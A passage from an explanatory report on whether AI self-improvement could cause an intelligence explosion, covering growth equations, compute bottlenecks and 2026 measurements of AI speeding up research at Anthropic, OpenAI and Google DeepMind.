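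The comparison is reasonable for office work, but AI that does physical work also needs robots, which someone has to build, install and insure. The delay also matters more than Binder suggests. If automated industry doubled every year, roughly as he calculates, a ten-year delay would leave it about a thousand times smaller on any given date, though it would reach the same size ten years later. Ten years is short on the scale of a century, but even a two-year delay would turn a hard takeoff into a soft one in the physical world.

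### Restraint between rival states

A government could also ban the robots. Binder doubts that a ban would last, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would be hugely profitable. If one American state banned it, the factories would move to a neighboring state. If the United States banned it and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. A joint ban would require both countries to stop every other country from building one.

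Kapoor and Narayanan describe how hard such agreements are to enforce. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and even that was feasible only because bombs need enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since its core techniques are widely known and rival states can catch up within months. They would prefer governments to strengthen society's defences rather than restrict what companies can release.

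Their argument is mostly about software. An industrial explosion also needs mines, power stations and chip factories, which take years to build and are hard to hide. Governments might find these facilities easier to control than a file of model weights.

Governments may also have a reason to restrict AI before the economic gains arrive. Jones warns that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because an attacker needs to break only one important link, such as the financial system. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A serious attack could therefore lead governments to impose strict rules while most firms still made little use of AI.

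A forum user commenting on a repost of Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objects that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. The objection is fair, since we can't infer from his growth calculations what governments will allow. One recent case gives mixed evidence on that question. Lawfare reports that on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The government was willing to stop a leading American company despite competition with China, but it let the models return on 1 July, less than three weeks later.

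## What self-improvement must do, mathematically, to explode

Governments will only have to decide whether to stop a software explosion if one is possible. Economists and AI researchers have written equations for how growing research effort and increasingly difficult discoveries affect progress, to work out how strong the feedback must be to cause an explosion.

### The exponent r

Many models of self-improvement use one equation for an AI's ability, A:

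dA/dt = bA^r.

The constant b sets the starting pace, and r is the percentage by which improvement speeds up when ability rises by 1 per cent. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, bA^(r−1). Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| r | How A grows | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
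| 0 | In a straight line | 2 times |
| 0.5 | With the square of time | 1.41 times |
| 1 | Exponentially | The same |
| 1.39 | To infinity at a finite date | 0.76 times |
| 2 | To infinity at a finite date | 0.5 times |

If r is below 1, ability still grows without limit, but its doublings take longer and longer. If r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. With a starting growth rate of g, that time is

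1 / ((r − 1)g).

If A starts out growing at 25 per cent a year, it becomes infinite after 4 years when r is 2, but after 40 years when r is 1.1. An explosion in the mathematical sense can therefore be a soft takeoff.

### Jones's model of research

Most estimates of r start from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995, long before his work on weak links:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

In Jones's version, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up discovery. At λ = 0.5, doubling their number makes discovery only 1.41 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. At β = 1, a fixed number of researchers adds the same amount to A every year, so the percentage growth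 rate falls as A rises.

With human researchers, technology can grow at a steady rate only if their number keeps growing:

growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of L.

AI removes the need for more people. Suppose A now measures how much research work an AI gets out of each unit of computing, and C is the amount of computing. The supply of AI labour is then L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

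dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β), so r = 1 + λ − β.

Growth explodes if λ is greater than β. Doubling A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Ord uses this definition of r, but some researchers use r for the ratio λ / β, often called the return to research. Both versions exceed 1 when λ is greater than β.

In the steady-growth formula, the return is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so it is easy to estimate in principle. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that software efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, which would put the return above 1.

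Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worked out how fast such an explosion would be. They averaged estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill had made for three fields of AI research, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling would then take 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take

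4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) = 17 months.

By then, software would be improving more than ten times as fast as at the start.

That value of λ is odd because it means that twice as many researchers make discoveries 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones's model assumes that they get in one another's way. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, progress would slow very slightly. A new fit with λ held at 1 might lower β too, so the ratio is more reliable than either number alone. But even the ratio is uncertain. The central estimates for the three fields run from 1.2 to 1.9, and for two of them the 90 per cent range extends below 1. The data also come from years when computing grew quickly, so some of the apparent progress in software may have come from more hardware. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, so the true return could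 be higher.

### Adding up the feedback loops

Jones's equation treats an AI as a certain number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general test based on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. They trace every loop that leads from better algorithms back to still better ones, multiply the elasticities along each loop, and add the results. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even with a fixed supply of people and computing.

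To use invented figures, suppose that algorithms that are 1 per cent better make further discoveries 0.3 per cent faster without any help from AI. They also make AI 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of capability makes discovery 0.4 per cent faster. The total is

0.3 + (2 × 0.4) = 1.1,

so progress accelerates. If people had to check more of the AI's work and the 0.4 fell to 0.3, the total would be 0.9 and growth would slow. In Jones's model with AI researchers, the direct loop contributes 1 − β and the loop through AI labour contributes λ, so the sum is r.

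Elasticities can also fall as AI improves, because AI research has weak links too. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably speed up some parts of training a model more than others, causing "growth spurts" that end when the slower parts limit overall progress.

Other loops go through the economy, where better AI earns money that can buy more computing power. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth explodes if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors produce infinite growth within six years. Because these loops depend on building hardware, an explosion driven by them would probably be slower than one in software alone.

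### Fifteen per cent a point

To apply their test to real AI, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many benchmarks into one score. Leaving out the economic loops, they rearrange the condition as

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points from better algorithms > 1.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 6.5 points to the index, so a doubling adds about 4.5. (The number 2.7 is e, the base of natural logarithms.) The gain in research effort per point must therefore be more than

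1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.15, or 15 per cent.

For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4.

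Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, and it came from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But 9 per cent is an average over a period when the gain per point was probably rising. If it rose steadily from zero, the gain from the latest point was about 17 per cent, which is already above the threshold. With the same steady rise, if the true gain was twofold instead of fourfold, the latest point added only about 9 per cent.

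The threshold is also uncertain. It would be only 8 per cent if the return to research were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's three central estimates. That estimate counts only researchers as research effort, while Cunningham and colleagues also count computing, so the two figures are not strictly interchangeable. Still, plausible changes to the inputs can move the result to either side of the threshold.

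### Narrow and broad acceleration

An explosion in software might not speed up anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI find better algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. The explosion requires only narrow capability in the feedback loop. AI could become very good at optimising code and proving theorems, where a computer can check the answer, and still improve slowly at running a factory, where useful data are scarce.

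For broad capability to accelerate as well, it has to keep benefiting from better algorithms. Suppose the loops in AI research add up to 1.2, so algorithms improve faster and faster. If each 1 per cent improvement also weakens the effect of algorithms on broad capability by 0.3 per cent, the total for broad capability is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. That is below 1, so its growth slows even though algorithms keep accelerating.

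Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. Such an acceleration would have little effect on the physical world at first. But a narrow system might discover how AI can learn new tasks from very few examples, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Cotra's forecast that AI will learn physical skills from little data depends on a discovery like this.

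### Why generation time matters

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but AI improves in rounds. Someone has to design a change, test it, and often train a new model before the next round can build on it. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. It differs from the doubling time, which also depends on how much each round achieves. A round that doubles ability in one month and a round that quadruples it in two months have the same doubling time but different generation times.

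Ord proves that ability becomes infinite at a finite date only under two conditions, and that together they are enough:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many rounds.
- The gains add up to more than any finite amount.

Large gains in ability cannot make up for rounds of self-improvement that shorten too slowly. If the rounds last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so ability never becomes infinite, however much each round adds. If round n instead lasts 1/n^1.01 years, the total length is finite, and gains as small as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are enough to make ability infinite within that time.

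Solomonoff's example, with doublings that take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, meets both conditions. The table starts from a speed of 1 and shows how the example changes if no doubling can take less than three months, or less than one month.

| Years elapsed | No minimum | Three-month minimum | One-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | No finite value | 32 | 64 |
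| 5 | – | 512 | 260,000 |
| 6 | – | 8,200 | 1.1 billion |

Until the minimum takes effect, the three cases are identical. After that, growth is exponential, and with a three-month minimum, speed increases 16-fold every year. A minimum generation time therefore prevents speed from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it still allows a hard takeoff. If every round took three months but successive rounds multiplied ability by 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, ability would rise about a thousandfold in one year and 69-billion-fold in two.

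The minimum could matter soon after an explosion began. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes only 15 days, whereas large training runs can last three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, but nobody knows how far that can go. Some rounds take only seconds, such as when an AI rewrites the software that organises its work, but Ord expects the gains from these to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, adds that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next, and that checking new systems may take more resources.

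Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit with a different model. He divides the boost that an improvement gives to later research by the amount it makes further progress harder. Like Yudkowsky's k, this "reproduction number", R, has to be above 1 for small gains to grow from one development cycle to the next. They then grow at a rate of at most

ln R / length of the cycle.

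At R = 1.5, an extra gain takes at least ten months to double if each cycle lasts six months, but less than two months if each cycle lasts one month. More money or computing can speed up progress without pushing R above 1, so fast progress alone is not evidence that AI has begun to amplify itself.

Burtsev also shows that an explosion can span more than one company. Suppose R is 0.7 within each of two companies, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither could sustain an explosion alone, but their combined R is 1.1, which is enough. This supports Hanson's view that many projects could drive a takeoff by building on one another's work.

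### How many researchers can work at once

Jones's equation also assumes that extra researchers are always useful. At λ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers make discoveries a thousand times as fast, whatever tools they have. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find changes, install them and test them, probably several times.

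Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that existing tools limit how many researchers can usefully work at once. If the tools for dividing up work improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but not keep it rising.

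AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and records without years of training. However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

### More efficient or more intelligent

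When A measures efficiency, an explosion produces an enormous amount of AI labour but not necessarily a more intelligent AI. Ord therefore calls it a "labour explosion". He thinks it may be a lower limit on what self-improvement could do, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But there is no agreed scale for intelligence to replace efficiency in the equation.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects to treating quantity and quality as interchangeable. In Jones's model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates efficiency, the amount of work AI gets from each unit of computing, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

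Efficiency and capability both have to improve. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research. With half the tasks automated and the elasticity of substitution Tadepalli uses (0.61), even unlimited AI labour would make research output only about six times as large. If only capability improves, the same computing has to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows.

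Tadepalli calculates separate returns to research for efficiency and capability, both of which must exceed 1 for an explosion. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Of 200,000 simulations with different inputs, 49 per cent led to an explosion. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the range of published estimates. His finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, since efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations.

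The model leaves out the computing that experiments need and assumes that some tasks will always remain for people. It also treats an AI with better judgement than any human as only more efficient at choosing research directions. If a few brilliant ideas could replace years of routine work, the model would underestimate how explosive progress could be.

### What the equations leave open

A return above 1 cannot last forever, because hardware and algorithms have physical limits. The distance to those limits matters as much as r, but it is not in the equations. With the figures Chan and colleagues use, an explosion that stopped after three doublings would make software eight times as efficient, and the rate of improvement would peak at a little over twice the starting rate. After nine doublings, software would be 512 times as efficient.

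Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can't prove or rule out that growth is heading for infinity without assumptions about what happens later. A return above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, but the return could still fall.

The choice of scale can also mislead. Suppose we measure an AI by how long it works on average before making a mistake. That time becomes infinite if the AI stops making mistakes on one kind of task, even if it can't do anything else. A popular measure, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, has a similar weakness.

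Ord doesn't think any of this makes self-improvement safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

Growth in space has a different limit. If a civilisation spreads in all directions at a constant speed, even the speed of light, its volume grows with the cube of time. If its resources grow in proportion to that volume, r is only 2/3, and each doubling takes 26 per cent longer than the last.

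## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

Whether self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. Early evidence came mostly from asking programmers, who judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. In February 2026, METR reported that newer tools seemed to save time, but that the trials had become unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Anthropic used a staff survey in its risk report that month. METR reviewed the report in May and concluded that the survey was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and the way its questions were framed.

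Later in 2026, better evidence came from inside three leading AI companies and from a test of research skill.

### A twofold speed-up at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

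The main published evidence is a set of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimate depends on which models and methods go into it:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

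METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The scores of public models alone could also fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that unreleased models rule this out, because their scores kept climbing quickly afterwards. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew the graph and got quite a good fit with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If that fit is right, progress has sped up, but by less than the headline figure.

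METR based its judgement mostly on evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic removed the majority of what the team found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers. The twofold figure is therefore partly an expert opinion. It also covers tasks with clear right answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

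### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The team was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

One such factor could be reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through problems step by step. A LessWrong comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak to explain that change. Anthropic's scores showed a similar change a year later, so Anthropic may simply have caught up with the same technique. Epoch AI also found that progress became two to three times as fast around the arrival of reasoning models, although one index showed no acceleration.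 The timing makes reasoning training a serious alternative explanation. METR had access to internal data that might rule it out, but the public cannot check.

Another possible factor is computing for experiments, which is separate from the computing that trains the final model. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), the pace of software progress follows a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

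pace ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental computing^0.45.

If AI tripled Anthropic's research labour, the company would want more chips to test the extra ideas. If Anthropic tripled its chips too, the pace of research would triple, but labour would account for only 55 per cent of the rise (measured in logarithms). Multiplying METR's 80 per cent by that share leaves 44 per cent for AI. Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, not from purchase records. Separating the effect of labour from that of chips matters because a software-only explosion would have to continue without more chips.

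Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the opposite assumption, that computing stayed on its old trend, and works out how much more labour Anthropic would need:

1. Total progress comes from better software and more training compute. If software used to supply between half and two-thirds of it, software must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, given the uncertainty.
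2. If labour and experimental computing matter equally, the pace rises with the square root of labour. Labour must then rise by 2² to 3², or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times the old amount.

Anthropic's employees informally report a 12-fold gain, but such reports have the weaknesses of any staff survey. If computing power for experiments grew as much as labour, the answer in the second step would be 2 to 3 times instead of 4 to 9 times. We therefore can't tell from the twofold figure whether AI makes Anthropic's researchers three times or ten times as productive.

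### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic added in the private version of the report that it might plausibly have exceeded this factor. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

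Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic has the best data, but its statement is a forecast and does not confirm METR's estimate of what has already happened.

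### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI published a different kind of measurement. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, reports how well its models predict text before any training in reasoning or conversation. The test is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. The score, called log-perplexity or loss, falls as prediction improves. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and counts per token, as is usual, a loss of L means that the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−L):

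| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, loss would take five to six months to fall from 0.76 to the range in the last row.

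The acceleration is surprising because, under standard scaling laws, loss should fall by less each year if computing grows at a steady rate.

But sevenfold is a poor estimate of how much AI progress as a whole sped up. At 0.022 a year, the first line falls by only 0.07 in more than three years, less than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. Most models after GPT-4 and before 2026 must therefore have improved very slowly on this measure. OpenAI made large gains in those years by teaching models to reason, and Pachocki notes that reasoning doesn't reduce the loss. So part of the sevenfold difference arises because the loss reflected the company's main advances only in the later period.

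The curve also doesn't show what caused the improvement. Better algorithms, more computing and better data could all lower the loss, and either people or AI could have found the better algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks gains in computing efficiency are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. That would fit a software feedback loop, but a fast-growing human research team could produce the same curve. Pachocki says an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in this kind of training could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027, which suggests he thinks it hasn't happened yet.

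### Choosing the right experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the skill of deciding which experiments to run, which many people expected to remain human for longer. On eight open-ended AI research problems, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. They also recruited 24 human experts.

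Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts on the test's problems. Models' efficiency on the test had doubled about every three months since December 2025. By that trend, AI matched the best human attempts around the middle of 2026.

This is direct evidence about research judgement, and the comparison with the best attempts makes the test demanding. But eight problems are a small sample. A recruited expert also lacks the months of context that a company's own researchers build up, and the largest experiments may require different judgement from those small enough to use in a test. Skill at research design also does not carry over to all work. Opus 5.5 completes only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard.

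### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report released with a new model that October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. The new model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing and organisational investment. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

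The 88 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A programmer who once spent a day on a change and now spends five minutes directing an AI to make it still counts as steering. Involvement could therefore stay near 100 per cent while output rose tenfold. The steady index is more informative because it measures results.

Seven weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the report. He described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help could be a major factor without speeding up progress if it only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer models.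 He gave no measurement, so the October report is the better evidence.

Google's result can be consistent with those from Anthropic and OpenAI, because each company used its own index, starting date and models. If the explanation from reasoning training is right, Anthropic compared its recent progress with an unusually slow period, whereas Google may have had no such period. The companies may also differ in how much they rely on AI for research. But if AI gave every laboratory a tenfold increase in research labour, it would be hard to explain why Google's index didn't bend at all. The evidence fits a moderate speed-up that varies between companies better than a large one across the industry.

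### Computing power as a brake

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only a minority of that went to the final training runs of models it released, and the rest paid for experiments and other research. So even an unlimited supply of AI researchers might have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

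How serious the wait becomes depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the same quantity that governs weak links in the wider economy. The table uses the weights from Greenblatt's formula and keeps the number of chips fixed:

| Increase in research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.0 times the pace | 3.5 times | 4.8 times |
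| 100 times | 2.2 times | 13 times | 35 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 times | 45 times | 320 times |

At σ = 0.5, the pace cannot exceed 2.2 times its starting level, and an explosion stops almost immediately. At σ = 2, chips hardly matter. Yet with ten times the labour, the pace in the three cases differs by only a little more than a factor of two, less than the uncertainty in METR's figures.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research computing, they found that labour and chips were good substitutes, so a shortage of chips would do little to stop an explosion. They then assumed that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models of the day. A company with a hundred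 times more chips can run no more of these experiments if the largest models have also become a hundred times bigger. Under that assumption, they found that labour and chips were complements, so a shortage of chips would stop an explosion.

The data can't show which assumption is right. Four companies over ten years make a small sample, and staff and computing grew together for most of that time, so it is hard to separate their effects. The case that matters for an intelligence explosion is a sudden abundance of researchers without more chips, and no company in the sample experienced it.

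Tom Davidson argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the new evidence rules out the strongest version of the claim that computing limits progress. He says AI has already roughly doubled the pace of progress by adding labour, and computing hasn't prevented this. By Cotra's reasoning, software at Anthropic is improving 2 to 3 times as fast, and the upper part of that range exceeds the 2.2 ceiling in the table. But if Anthropic also bought more chips for experiments, as Tadepalli expects, the ceiling would have risen too. Davidson still finds it plausible that computing will limit progress later. He also says many important algorithms might work only at large scale, in which case researchers couldn't discover them with small tests.

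From 2019 to 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700, according to Cunningham and colleagues. That is about 2.6-fold a year, but companies were adding computing throughout, so the record can't be used to tell how fast algorithms would improve without that increase. In the simulations in Tadepalli's earlier paper, which leave out the computing needed for experiments, how fast efficiency improved mattered most. An explosion happened in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

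There is some evidence that limited computing for experiments will not slow AI research much in the near future. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. *TasteVal* suggests that AI can also make better use of the available computing by wasting fewer experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, using experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently would multiply the pace of research by 2.3^0.45, an increase of about 45 per cent, with no new chips.

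### Whether anyone has observed self-improvement

El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had observed any of the requirements for an intelligence explosion. The article, written at the end of November 2025, makes three claims that later evidence can test.

El Louadi's claim that no AI had shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement has held up. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". El Louadi also stressed that humans had conceived every major breakthrough in how models are built. None of the 2026 measurements shows an AI inventing a new kind of model without human help.

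However, an explosion can begin before AI is fully autonomous, because feedback starts when AI makes its developers faster. The article's threshold is too high to detect this stage.

The claim that loss curves show no acceleration now looks weak, because OpenAI's curve bent sharply within months. The article's graph could not have shown such a bend, because El Louadi calculated its "observed" line from the growth of computing and a standard, smooth scaling law rather than from measured losses.

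His third claim was that rising costs proved diminishing returns. Annual spending on AI research and development had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. This comparison is a poor way to measure diminishing returns, because scores can't exceed 100 per cent and gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. Diminishing returns are real, though, and every serious model of self-improvement includes them.

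El Louadi was right that AI lacked autonomy, but wrong to treat this as evidence that there was no feedback loop. As of December 2026, it is reasonable to accept that AI speeds up AI research but doubt that the loop can sustain itself, because the estimated gain is still around or below the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated.

### A soft takeoff so far

The record so far looks like the early part of a soft takeoff. The pace of progress at one leading company roughly doubled over about a year, while outside evaluators watched and the company warned investors. Progress elsewhere sped up less, or not measurably. AI has helped improve itself for many months without stalling or exploding, which is modest evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction that few systems would stay long between those outcomes.

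A hard takeoff could still follow. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her estimate that Anthropic's software is improving 2 to 3 times as fast puts the company close to the schedule in *AI 2027*, where AI triples the speed of algorithmic progress by January 2027. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo had judged that events were moving at only 65 per cent of the scenario's speed.

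The scenario then requires research to speed up much more steeply, to about 50 times its normal pace by September 2027. If σ = 1 and the number of chips stayed fixed, that would take more than a thousand times the research labour. A multiplier of 3 or 4 that month would be strong evidence against the scenario, while one above 10 would suggest that neither a shortage of computing power nor the growing difficulty of finding new ideas had yet slowed the feedback loop.

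## How far thinking can replace experiments in developing new technology

Even if AI research sped up a hundredfold, the resulting AI would still have to invent new physical technology. Cotra forecasts near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two after superhuman AIs start work, which assumes that they could invent such technology quickly. JS Denain and Anson Ho question this assumption in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, a July 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter. They find it quite plausible that AI would far surpass human experts once it automated AI research, but they doubt that a lack of brilliant workers is the main thing holding technology back. A nuclear weapon is much harder to develop than an axe, yet forecasters have mostly studied how good AI will be rather than how hard each technology is to develop.

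### Estimating how hard a technology is

Denain and Ho propose a method with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it precisely. Their example is a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. Make assumptions about AI, such as the number of AI workers, how fast they think, how much computing each one needs and what machines they can control.
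3. Estimate how long these workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Binder's solar power design appears to be the only public example. Forecasts of economic growth are a poor substitute, because a world a hundred times richer might still be unable to reach the stars.

What a superintelligence would do may be impossible to predict, so Denain and Ho suggest starting with an easier case, a billion AIs that each match the best human experts at nearly all mental work. If those AIs could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If they failed, smarter ones might still succeed, but the exercise would still reveal the obstacle the smarter ones would have to overcome.

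### Designing what nobody can build yet

The method extends exploratory engineering, a term from Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology. Drexler defines it as "designing things that we can't yet build" (quoted in McCray (2015), *Exploratory Engineering and Solar Sailing*). According to LessWrong's *exploratory engineering*, this kind of design leads to an understanding of what future factories could produce, rather than to a product as ordinary design does. A good exploratory design shows that a machine is compatible with known physics.

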